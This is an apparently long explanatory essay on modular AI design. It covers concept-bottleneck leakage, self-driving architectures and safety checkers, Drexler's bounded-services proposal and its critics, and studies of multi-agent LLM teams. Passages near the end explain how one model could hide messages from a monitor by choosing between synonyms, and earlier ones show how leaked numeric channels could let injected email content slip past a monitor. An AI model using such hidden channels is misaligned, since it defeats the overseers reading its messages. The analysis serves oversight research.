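In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) gave X-ray models only one concept at a time. When a predictor used the concept's true value to estimate the arthritis grade, its error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Independently trained models did about as badly. Jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. Their predicted value for the single concept must therefore have carried information about the arthritis grade beyond the concept itself.

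*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes another test, in which the answer was yes if at least two of three unrelated yes-or-no concepts were true. The researchers labelled only two of the concepts, so the true labels left some cases undecided. A network that used those labels ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 87.5% of the time. A jointly trained model with the same two concepts did so 99.9% of the time, because its concept estimates also carried information about the third.

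Leakage can also occur when modules are trained separately, if the messages between them are continuous numbers. Mahinpei and colleagues trained one network to estimate the probability that a handwritten digit was a 4 and the probability that it was a 5, then trained another to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two probabilities. The second network's data contained no 4s or 5s, so the true concepts were useless, yet it was right 69% of the time instead of the expected 50%. A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the probabilities reveal something about the shape of every digit.

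Ordinary accuracy tests can miss leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that were each about 99% accurate on both the concepts and the answer. When they replaced the estimated concepts with true ones, one model did as well as an answer predictor trained on true concepts, while the other did 30 points worse. Putting more weight on the concepts in joint training reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. Models with independently trained parts that exchanged only yes-or-no values had leakage scores close to zero.

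But a low leakage score does not guarantee a useful interface. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage from concepts to answers in four designs. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, and two more elaborate designs scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. An overseer who reads accurate concepts from such a model may learn little about how it reached its answer.

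### A gain and a loss with one cause

In the email example, one signal both accounts for the whole gain in accuracy and makes the field misleading. The X-ray and three-concept experiments show the same connection. When a message format leaves out something useful, training on the final result rewards the parts for sending it anyway, in an unlabelled form. Similar pressure may affect the reasoning that language models write out.

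In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that some leakage is desirable because experts can rarely list every concept a task needs, so a model without any leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. The paper proposes also training the model to give good answers when all its concepts have been corrected, which can preserve both accuracy and people's ability to intervene. This training answers the objection that corrections make a leaky model worse, but it does not make the leaked information readable. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that concepts from an incomplete list can never fully explain a prediction, with or without leakage.

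That reply is reasonable for a doctor who wants the most accurate second opinion, but it is less reassuring for containment. If the reader can use spare digits to pass the planner information about a boiler, an attacker's email may be able to influence the planner through the same digits, and a monitor that rounds them will not detect it.

Some benefits of joint training don't require a leak. Reader B made better payments by being accurate where it mattered, and its forms remained readable. Sequential training lets a later module adapt to an earlier one's mistakes, but *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) calls it a compromise because the concept predictor never learns from the final answer. The digit experiment shows that the developer would also need to limit the messages to a few discrete values.

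The developer can then compare performance with and without that limit. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest treating a large difference as a sign that the concepts are unsuitable or need refining. For the email assistant, a yes-or-no field for conditions would restore the lost accuracy in a form the household can read and would leave an attacker almost no room to add instructions.

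## Self-driving cars as a test case

Self-driving cars are a practical test of the arguments about joint training. Several companies began with separate modules and later moved towards joint training, and simulators and crash reports provide evidence about the results.

### Why companies left the classic pipeline

The classic self-driving design has four stages. Perception turns camera, radar and lidar data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will go, planning chooses the car's path, and control turns that path into steering, acceleration and braking. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) explains that fixed interfaces let engineers check or replace one module without rechecking the whole system, as long as that module meets its specification.

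However, a list of objects can leave out something the planner needs. If it describes a cyclist only by position and speed, the planner can't tell that she has just looked over her shoulder and may be about to turn. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers may tune perception to improve detection scores that have little to do with good driving.

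The stages also depend on each other. Whether a driver in the next lane will slow down depends on whether the self-driving car starts to merge, so the car has to predict the driver's response to plan its move, but that response depends on the move it plans. Ullrich and colleagues warn that checking the modules separately has limits in such cases. Every value passed between the modules may be allowed while the system as a whole still drives badly.

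Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave another reason for abandoning modules. He said the modular approach was "so much easier to debug" but that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. A driver has to decide, for instance, how far to cross the centre line to give a cyclist more room, and writing a rule for every such tradeoff is hard.

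Wayve, a start-up founded in 2017, trained one network for the whole driving task. It rejected what its chief executive, Alex Kendall, called the classical robotics approach of splitting driving into components and engineering most of them by hand. Wayve argues that its network adapts more easily to new cities. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, describes an early industry practice of using separate models to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, says that this "modular spaghetti becomes unmaintainable at scale".

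All three companies have a product to promote, and none supports these statements by comparing old and new software under equal conditions. Elluswamy's remark about debugging is the most credible, because he is conceding an advantage of the design that Tesla gave up.

### Two comparisons from 2023

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, tested joint training with a system called UniAD. It has modules that track objects, map the road, forecast motion, predict which patches of ground will be occupied, and plan a path. The modules exchange lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns. Each module has its own loss, but the researchers train them all together. They compared UniAD with versions that lacked some of the modules or the links between them:

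| Design | Average distance from the human driver's path | Planned paths that hit something |
|---|---|---|
| All five tasks, with separate outputs from shared features | 1.15 m | 0.94% |
| Planning only | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
| Tracking, mapping and motion forecasts feed the planner | 1.01 m | 0.72% |
| All five modules linked | 1.00 m | 0.43% |

Joint training worked best when the network kept its labelled intermediate tasks, which supports training modules together rather than removing them. The comparison did not include the classic pipeline, in which developers train the modules separately and then connect them.

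Part of the improvement may also come from an ordinary optimisation step that uses the occupancy map to push the planned path away from occupied ground. In a separate test of the planner's components, adding this step lowered the average collision rate from 0.73% to 0.53%.

A more serious problem is that these tests were open-loop, meaning the system planned a path for each moment of a recorded drive but the car never followed it. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that a small network given only the car's own motion matched the best systems on such tests. By that paper's measure, 0.37% of the small network's paths hit something, compared with 0.62% of UniAD's. These tests are therefore weak evidence about safety, because a network with no information about other cars can do better on them than one that has it.

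In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows its plan and has to deal with the consequences. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, used such tests to compare hand-written planners with learned ones. Their starting point was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule more than twenty years old for following the car ahead:

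acceleration = *a*·[1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^δ − (*s*\*/*s*)²]

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ is its target speed, *s* is the gap to the car ahead and *s*\* is the safety margin. Engineers choose *a* and δ, which in this example are 1 m/s² and 4. A car at half its target speed, with a gap of twice the safety margin, accelerates at 1 − 0.06 − 0.25 = 0.69 m/s². If the gap shrinks to the safety margin, the acceleration falls to −0.06 m/s² and the car begins to slow down. An engineer can trace any braking to one of the two subtracted terms.

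Dauner and colleagues' planner, PDM-Closed, applies this rule at five target speeds and three positions across the lane. It simulates four seconds of each of the 15 resulting paths and scores them for safety, progress and comfort. If even the best path would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard. On 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan, a simulator based on real drives, PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100 when the other cars reacted to it. The old IDM rule scored 77, and the best learned planner scored 72.

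Open-loop tests gave nearly the opposite ranking. PDM-Closed scored 42, while a small network that ignored all other road users scored 86. That network scored about 50 in closed-loop tests.

PDM-Closed had several advantages that a real car would lack. It received a detailed map and the exact position of every object, and its formula for scoring paths closely resembled the benchmark's. It also never changed lanes. The learned planners received perfect object data too, so the study compared rules with learning inside a modular system. It did not test whether a modular system drives better than an undivided one.

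### Where closed-loop tests stand in 2026

Learned planners have since nearly caught up on the same nuPlan scenarios, and the best results now come from combining learning with rules. The first three rows below come from Dauner and colleagues, the next three from figures collected by Look (2026) in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, and the last from *Mosaic*, by Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026).

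| Planner | Type | Score when other cars replay a recording | Score when other cars react |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rules | 76 | 77 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 93 | 92 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 90 | 83 |
| CaRL | Learned | 91 | 91 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Learned and rules | 94 | 93 |
| Mosaic | Learned and rules | 96 | 94 |

Replaying the human driver's path scores 94 when the other cars follow their recordings, so this benchmark leaves little room to tell good planners apart.

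*Shift & Drift* (2026) gave the planners a harder test by moving them to new cities, where PDM-Closed's score fell from 93 to 48 and Diffusion Planner's fell from 90 to 37. Planners trained to imitate human drivers were more likely to fail dangerously, for example by colliding, while rule-based planners were more likely to make too little progress.

The simulated traffic in nuPlan may also favour planners built on the IDM rule, because its reacting cars follow the same rule. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) introduced more realistic traffic, learned planners clearly improved.

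Look's own experiment kept UniAD's perception frozen and replaced only its planner with one of 16 textbook methods. Instead of perfect object data, these planners received UniAD's readable outputs, such as detected objects, forecasts of their motion and the drivable area. The test was closed-loop and used realistic images reconstructed from real drives.

Nine of the 16 planners scored higher than UniAD's own planner, and the best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8. UniAD's planner hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, compared with 13 for the best textbook planner. But the textbook planner did no better than UniAD's against cars that steered straight at it.

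The experiment also shows how modules help people locate faults. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to the planner. Nobody could make this swap in a network that produced only steering commands.

UniAD's planner received rich learned features, whereas the textbook planners worked from a readable summary, so a narrower interface doesn't have to make driving worse. However, UniAD's planner is from 2023, and learned planners can do better. WA-JEPA, a newer learned model, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. In a different closed-loop test, *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) raised UniAD's score from 45 to 59 by changing how it learned to choose its speed and adding a new learned planning component.

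The most direct recent evidence for joint training comes from *UniTeD* (2026), which compared separate and unified perception and planning using the same kind of planner. The unified version scored 2.8 points higher on a 100-point scale. This suggests that separating perception from planning modestly reduces capability, although other road users do not react to the car in that kind of test.

### What Waymo's modules exchange

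Dragomir Anguelov, a research leader at Waymo, points out that "end-to-end" names a way of training, not an architecture. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a design with separate modules that the company trains end to end:

1. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It works quickly and locates objects precisely.
2. A vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from camera images. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, this model can signal that the car should take another route.
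3. A "world decoder" receives the output of both encoders. It predicts what other road users will do, maps the road and proposes paths for the car.
4. A separate validation layer checks each proposed path.

The encoders send embeddings to the decoder, which are lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns in training. If the decoder proposes a bad path, the error signal changes what both encoders send next time. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. The system also produces objects and road elements in a form that people and ordinary programs can read, and Waymo uses these for simulation, evaluation and safety checks.

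Engineers can inspect the boundaries in this design, but its interfaces are not narrow. It resembles an email assistant whose reader sends the planner a structured form along with thousands of unlabelled numbers. Waymo's engineers can check whether the first encoder has listed every pedestrian, and Understanding AI counts such separate tests as an advantage of the design. But even when the list is correct, the decoder may have relied on something in the embeddings instead.

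Waymo has also built a more unified model, EMMA, which goes directly from camera images to planned paths. Waymo's researchers reported that it was poor at spatial reasoning and needed a lot of computation. Dolgov called such designs easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai said that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar. Neither executive gave test results, and Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants for the industry would favour Waymo.

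Tesla and Wayve promote the simplicity of a single network and expect it to win as data and computing power grow. But Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", and Understanding AI suggests that both sides exaggerate their differences. Because Waymo's design is a hybrid, the success of end-to-end training would not by itself show that modules had failed.

### What a separate checker can catch

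Waymo's validation layer resembles the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Simplex pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can verify. A switch lets the complex controller act only while the simple one could still bring the system to safety. If the switch acts early enough, engineers can contain the complex controller's faults without understanding them.

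*Mosaic* applies a similar idea to driving. A learned planner and PDM-Closed each propose a path, and a shared checker rejects any path that it predicts will cause an at-fault collision within two seconds. If it rejects both, the car brakes in a straight line.

A simple calculation shows why the strength of this braking matters. A car travelling at a steady speed *v* towards a stationary object will trigger the two-second check when it is 2*v* away. If it brakes at rate *b*, it needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop. Ignoring delays, it can therefore stop in time only if

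*v* ≤ 4*b*

The two planners' original emergency brake slowed the car at 4.05 m/s², which would be enough for speeds up to about 16 m/s (58 km/h). Le Large and colleagues raised this to 8 m/s², enough for speeds up to 32 m/s (115 km/h). The original check worked only at speeds below 5 m/s, and they removed that limit.

Each planner alone caused 25 at-fault collisions, and the combined system caused 16, so the shared checker prevented about a third of them. The system also recorded the reason for every rejected path, which helps oversight as well as containment.

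The remaining collisions are unsurprising. The checker assumes other road users will keep the same speed and direction, so it will miss a driver who suddenly swerves. Even a correct warning is of little use if braking cannot prevent the collision, as when another car steers into a stationary one.

On a real road, a checker has a further weakness if it uses the same perception system as the planner. If perception misses a pedestrian, the planner may choose a path through her, and the checker will approve it. Adding a second planner that uses the same list of objects would not prevent this common-mode failure.

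A path can also avoid collisions and still be wrong. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) links to a report that Waymo was recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis because they had driven into freeway construction zones. A checker can reject such paths only if it detects the closure and has a rule against entering it.

Waymo says its validation layer is independent and enforces traffic laws and hard limits based on physics. But the layer is itself based on AI, so engineers may find it harder to verify than the simple controller in Sha's design. Waymo also says the world decoder produces signals for validating paths. If the validation layer relies on those signals, some of its evidence comes from the model it is checking.

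### What the crash record can show

The best evidence from real roads is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Human drivers in the same four cities had 4.06 crashes per million miles, according to Smart Cities Dive, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

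Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Allowing for random variation, 64 crashes imply an underlying rate for Waymo of roughly 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles. Deciding which crashes to count creates more uncertainty, because companies have to report minor incidents that human drivers rarely report. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 such crashes instead of 64, so a few doubtful judgements would not reverse the result.

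Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower overall. TechSpot adds that Waymo drove mostly on city streets, and that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo's advantage over careful, sober drivers would therefore be smaller.

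These figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers did under the conditions studied, but much weaker evidence about why. Waymo gradually replaced many specialised models with a few large ones, and it published the design described above after the study period ended. The crash record may therefore cover several versions of the software, and it does not show how many crashes the validation layer prevented.

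Comparing Waymo with Tesla would not isolate the effect of architecture. Waymo uses lidar, radar, cameras and detailed maps, whereas Tesla relies on cameras. If a camera-only car misses a pedestrian in fog, the cause may be the missing sensors rather than how its developers trained the network. Supervision also differs, since much of Tesla's mileage comes from customers' cars in which a driver is supposed to watch the road and take over when needed. These drivers can prevent crashes that the software would have caused, but they may also cause others by trusting it too much.

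Driverless crash rates can't be compared across companies because reporting rules require companies to disclose crashes but not mileage. IIHS found that only Waymo disclosed how many miles its cars had driven without a person in control. A fair test of architecture would need modular and non-modular versions of the same system, with the same sensors, maps, training data and supervision. Researchers can come close to this in simulation, as UniTeD did, but no company has published such a comparison from public roads.

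## Building advanced AI from many bounded services

Eric Drexler's case for modular AI concerns large projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug, which people already divide among many specialists. He accepts that one agent may do well at a single task that requires split-second decisions, such as driving.

### Services instead of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a model called Comprehensive AI Services. Earlier writers on superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people, mostly imagined a single agent that pursues its own goal and keeps improving itself. Drexler instead describes a growing collection of systems, each using limited time and resources to do a task that someone wants done. Together, these services could eventually do anything the single agent could. One of them would develop new services under human direction.

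A bounded service may still know a great deal. Drexler's 2018 talk of the same title gives the example of a translator that translates better because it knows everything about history, chemistry and human motives. It still only turns one text into another, and its job ends when the translation is finished.

Drexler expects systems built from bounded services to be safer for several reasons. A service with a deadline and a budget gains little from power it can't use before the task ends. Developers can restrict the information and resources that reach a service even if nobody understands the network inside it. Services can also compete with and criticise one another.

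He considers this path natural because AI research is a collection of fairly narrow technical tasks. As developers automate more of them, AI can speed up its own development without any one system rewriting itself. But he does not consider the path safe by default. He warns that services could help malicious people and make dangerous agents easier to build, and he calls for more study of when a group of services starts to act like an agent.

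### Proposing, judging, choosing and acting

Drexler later adapted the idea to language models and called it the open agency model. Several models propose plans in response to a prompt, and others compare and criticise them. People use these evaluations to choose a plan. Separate agents then carry it out in small steps, with schedules, budgets and some way of holding them to account.

For the email assistant, one model might draft three payment schedules for the month and another might point out that the second would overdraw the account. The householder would pick one, and the payer would carry it out within its €500 limit. The plan has to be written down to pass from one role to the next, so a person can inspect it and reject it if it's poorly explained. However, a person can't always understand a plan that software can execute.

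Drexler stresses that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". The planner, the critic and the payer could all be the same large model with different instructions and permissions.

### Tasks that do not divide

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler and published his objections in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019). He argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

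Ngo's example of a task that is hard to divide among services was writing his essay. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and reading and kept revising as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas and another write the essay.

He accepts that advanced AI may turn out to be modular. But he doubts that people could specify the modules, or even understand what passes between them, and still compete with systems that learn their own structure. He points out that if any useful computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would count as one, and the lobes together could be as dangerous as any other agent. He also expected many services to need the same abilities, which would make it efficient to merge them.

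Something also has to combine the services for each new task. Ngo argues that this coordinator would need broad knowledge and the ability to plan long-term, and that if it had goals of its own, it could use the services to pursue them. He guesses that Drexler would divide the coordinator into bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether such a system could compete.

The two agree on a good deal. Ngo thought that services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system, and that a superintelligence made of services would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe. But he expected unified agents to overtake service-based systems eventually.

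### Pressure to remove people

The writer Gwern Branwen objects that economic competition favours integrated agents over tools that wait for people to use them. Ngo gives the example of a chief executive who can no longer improve on the strategy one AI suggests or on how another carries it out. The company then has no reason to keep the executive and may merge the two systems and tell them to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it a more relevant threat than others.

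Delays from safety checks add to the pressure. Peter McCluskey, whom Robin Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, imagines people using AI services to cure cancer and checking that each subtask is compatible with human welfare. He thinks the checks might delay a cure by hours or by months compared with an agent working alone.

Drexler replies that competition gives leaders little reason to hand over strategic decisions. In his talk, he considers a military commander with superhuman planning services. The commander would not want a system to guess how many civilian deaths are acceptable, and would instead ask for several excellent plans with different tradeoffs. Strategy also unfolds slowly enough for the commander to have time to choose a plan.

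This is convincing for decisions that are rare, important and tied to someone's power, but less so for routine ones. Someone who approves forty household bills a month gains little from each decision and will probably be glad to stop. Many small decisions that nobody reviews can also add up to a large one.

### A judge as capable as what it judges

Suppose a developer adds a safety module that can veto any plan from the rest of the system. To detect every harmful plan, the safety module would have to predict consequences at least as well as the module that devised the plan. But if it is that capable and also trustworthy, the developer might as well put it in charge and discard the other modules.

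This is a strong objection to a module meant to judge everything. Narrower checks avoid it, since a program needs no understanding of finance to refuse a payment above €500. The open agency model instead allows the critic to be as capable as the planner but gives it no means of acting. A critic without access to the bank can do less damage than an equally capable agent that has it. The household's safety still depends on the critic's judgement, though, because a bad plan it recommends may well go ahead.

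Drexler proposes one such judge, a model that predicts what people would think of an action and whether they would broadly agree. He expects companies to build models like this anyway, to sell products or influence voters. Such models would provide common sense about what people object to, but people might also approve of a plan whose harm is hidden in its tenth step.

Some critics extend the objection to the whole design. They say that if developers split a system into services, either the services will lack the essential part of intelligence, or one service will contain it and be as hard to control as a single powerful agent. In a reply to critics, Drexler argues that developers can make even powerful AI systems so different from one another that they would almost certainly fail to cooperate against people. But current models often make the same mistakes, so a model that checks plans can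 miss the same flaw as the model that wrote them, even if the two don't collude.

### How much one service would cover

Hanson, an economist, thinks the critics and Drexler mainly disagree about "lumps", services that each cover a wide range of tasks because dividing them would be much less efficient. A big enough lump with the wrong values would be frightening.

Hanson compares the question with that of how large firms become. Marx and Engels expected a few giant firms to take over the economy, but he writes that most scholars today don't think unregulated firms would become huge. A firm tends to make something itself if the work needs close coordination with its central decisions or is hard to specify in a contract, and it buys most other things. Hanson expects AI to follow a similar pattern, because large software systems have always needed internal structure. In his view, those who fear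 giant AI firms should start with the policies that now favour size, such as taxes on exchanges between firms but not within them.

The comparison gives some reason to doubt that one system will do everything, but it leaves out that AI services, unlike most products, can all depend on the same model. A thousand small firms could each sell a narrow service while renting one model. The market would look fragmented, but a flaw in that model could affect every service.

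### What happens when agents work in teams

Teams of language-model agents provide a test of whether divided systems can compete. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study led by Google researchers, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, agents work alone and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
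- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate among themselves.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets agents exchange some messages directly.

The researchers tested these designs with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations. Teams and single agents had the same tools, prompts and total compute, so each agent in a team had less compute than an agent working alone. The table shows average success rates and how they changed relative to the single agent.

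| Task | Single agent | Best team | Change, best team | Change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2% | −15% |
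| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39% | −70% |

Across all tasks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%. The financial tasks divided well because one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third assessed operations. The Minecraft tasks were harder to divide usefully. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe and moved the stone into place. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which all the agents could already see, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

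These results support Ngo's claim that performance on some tasks falls a lot when developers divide them, and Drexler's claim that it improves on others. Teams generally helped less when the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If that pattern holds, teams will add less on any given task as models improve, although people will also give the models harder tasks. The results for fixing software and command-line work are less certain because each combination attempted only 20 tasks.

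Kim, Gu and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused, but they are easy to misread as increases in failed tasks. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Independent teams, for example, failed 63% of the time, compared with 53% for single agents.

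Teams in which members or an orchestrator checked the work made 23% fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent teams made about 5% more. But extra links between agents also caused more coordination failures, such as misread messages, as Perrow's theory would suggest. The rate of these failures rose from 1.8% in centralised teams to 12.4% in hybrid ones.

### Why teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined records of 1,642 runs from seven popular systems for building agent teams. They sorted the failures into 14 types and three broad categories:

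| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Ignoring the task's requirements, repeating steps, losing the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Not asking for clarification, ignoring another agent's input |
| Verification | 23.5% | Not checking the output properly |

"Misalignment" here means agents work at cross purposes, not that they have harmful goals. Each run used the same model for every role, so these breakdowns occurred even though the agents had identical abilities.

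The shares don't show how many failures a single agent would have avoided. An agent working alone can also ignore instructions or skip a check, though it has no other agents to ignore. Most of the runs used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which are now old models.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports similar failures among agents that estimated probabilities together. In one case, later agents in a chain gave a confident estimate without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view.

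The teams that Cemri and colleagues studied shared a workspace and an orchestrator, whereas Drexler's services might come from separate companies and keep their information private. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures in systems closer to Drexler's. These systems avoid some of the old problems, such as losing a shared conversation history, but they also have new ones. An agent may never discover that another agent has the ability it needs, or may find the right helper only if it happens to word the request well.

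### Newer models and longer tasks

*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Sander, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of different sizes on 89 command-line tasks. With GPT-5-mini, a single agent solved 29.6% of the tasks, three agents 34.1%, five agents 34.8% and seven agents 31.5%. The largest team often ran out of time. With the weaker GPT-5-nano, team size made little difference. A team of five using the newer GPT-5.3-Codex solved 71.5%, but the study did not test that model alone.

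The reviewers in these teams rarely objected. In the five-agent design, an "approver" could send work back, but did so in only 19 of 257 runs with GPT-5-mini. Sander and colleagues suspect that later agents accept the earlier ones' view of the task, so the approver has little reason to disagree once the tester has agreed with the solver. They recommend telling reviewers to look for faults. The low rate of objections matters for the open agency model because a critic that nearly always agrees adds little safety.

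Teams of agents seem to do better partly because they use more computation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gave single agents and five kinds of team the same amount of reasoning on questions that require several facts. The single agents did as well or better, unless something impaired their use of the text they were given. The theoretical argument relies on the data-processing inequality, which implies that the summaries agents pass to one another can lose information from the original text but can't add to it.

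But that argument assumes that an agent uses a long text as well as a short one. Real models tend to make more mistakes as the text grows. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh this against the information lost whenever one agent hands over to another. If step *t* fails with probability ε*ₜ*, an agent completes *L* steps with probability

(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − ε*_L*)

In their illustration, an agent reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The chance of error rises from about 1% on the first transaction to 5% by the 22nd, because the agent has more text to keep track of. A fresh agent starts again near 1%, but each handover has about a 2% chance of ruining the result. With these numbers, a single agent completes six transactions correctly 92% of the time, and a chain of agents that each handle up to five does so 91% of the time. For 20 transactions, the single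 agent succeeds 57% of the time and the chain 71%. For 100, the chain succeeds 16% of the time and the single agent almost never does.

Anchan and Sen then measured both effects with a real model on a ledger task. They predicted that the chain would outperform the single agent beyond about 10 transactions, and it did at 20, 50 and 100. They did not test shorter ledgers, where the single agent should have done better. The test covers only one model and one task, but it helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. They also cite a system that completed a million-step puzzle without error by giving each agent a single step.

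The quality of the division matters too. Anchan and Sen describe a study in which six automatic methods of organising agents mostly did worse than sampling several answers from one model and taking the most common. On one text-heavy task, however, a division designed by experts raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. This counts against Ngo's view that divisions people can understand will be uncompetitive, at least for tasks that experts understand well.

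A team of agents may also be worth using when it is no more accurate than a single agent. In *Specialists or Generalists?* (2026), a team graded essays using four model calls per essay instead of one. The team was better at identifying very weak essays, while the single agent was as good or better on average ones. The team combined its scores by a fixed rule, which made its grades easier to audit. A school that has to explain its grades might accept the extra model calls for that reason.

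### Dividing the roles or dividing the model

Drexler expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Ngo's prediction was better on this point, because one general model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions, and developers use such models as a common base. Drexler more accurately predicted how people would use them. Developers often run a general model as many limited instances, each with its own instructions, tools and budget, such as the solvers, testers and approvers in these experiments.

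A system whose instances all run on the same model is modular in its roles but not in its model. Separate roles limit what each instance can see and do, but each one still has all the model's knowledge, including how to forge an invoice, and all its blind spots. Methods such as GRAM divide the model instead, which limits what an instance knows but not what it may do with that knowledge.

Separate roles are also easier to undo than separate weights. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) finds in a pilot study that one agent carrying out a whole team's workflow can match a team of different models. If a single agent does the job equally well for less money, an operator can merge the roles by changing a few prompts and permissions, with no retraining. The economic pressure Branwen describes would then push operators to remove the boundaries that were supposed to keep the system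 safe.

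## What passes between language models, and what each may do

When all the agents in a team run on one model, only the messages they exchange and the permissions each one has separate them. The messages determine how much an overseer can read, and the permissions determine how much harm a faulty or misled agent can do. A developer can get one right and the other wrong, for example by keeping a clear message log but giving every agent access to the bank account.

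### How much a text message can carry

Most teams of language models exchange text, which is a fairly narrow interface because a model picks each token from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, so an 80-token message carries at most about 1,330 bits. The activations behind the message are far larger, at 800,000 bits per token if a small model stores 50,000 16-bit numbers for every token it has read. People, ordinary programs and other models can read, search and store text without knowing anything about the model that wrote it.

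Still, 1,330 bits can hold content that a reader would miss. Choosing between two synonyms in each of ten places is enough to encode any of 1,024 secret messages. A developer can look for such codes by paraphrasing each message before delivering it. If the receiving model then behaves differently, the exact wording may have carried a hidden meaning, but the paraphrase may also have lost some of the plain meaning. The email assistant's form is safer than free text because most of its fields accept only a date, a number or a name.

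Overseers can also read a model's chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this lets developers look for an intent to misbehave, but that monitors will miss some misbehaviour and developers may easily lose the ability to monitor this way.

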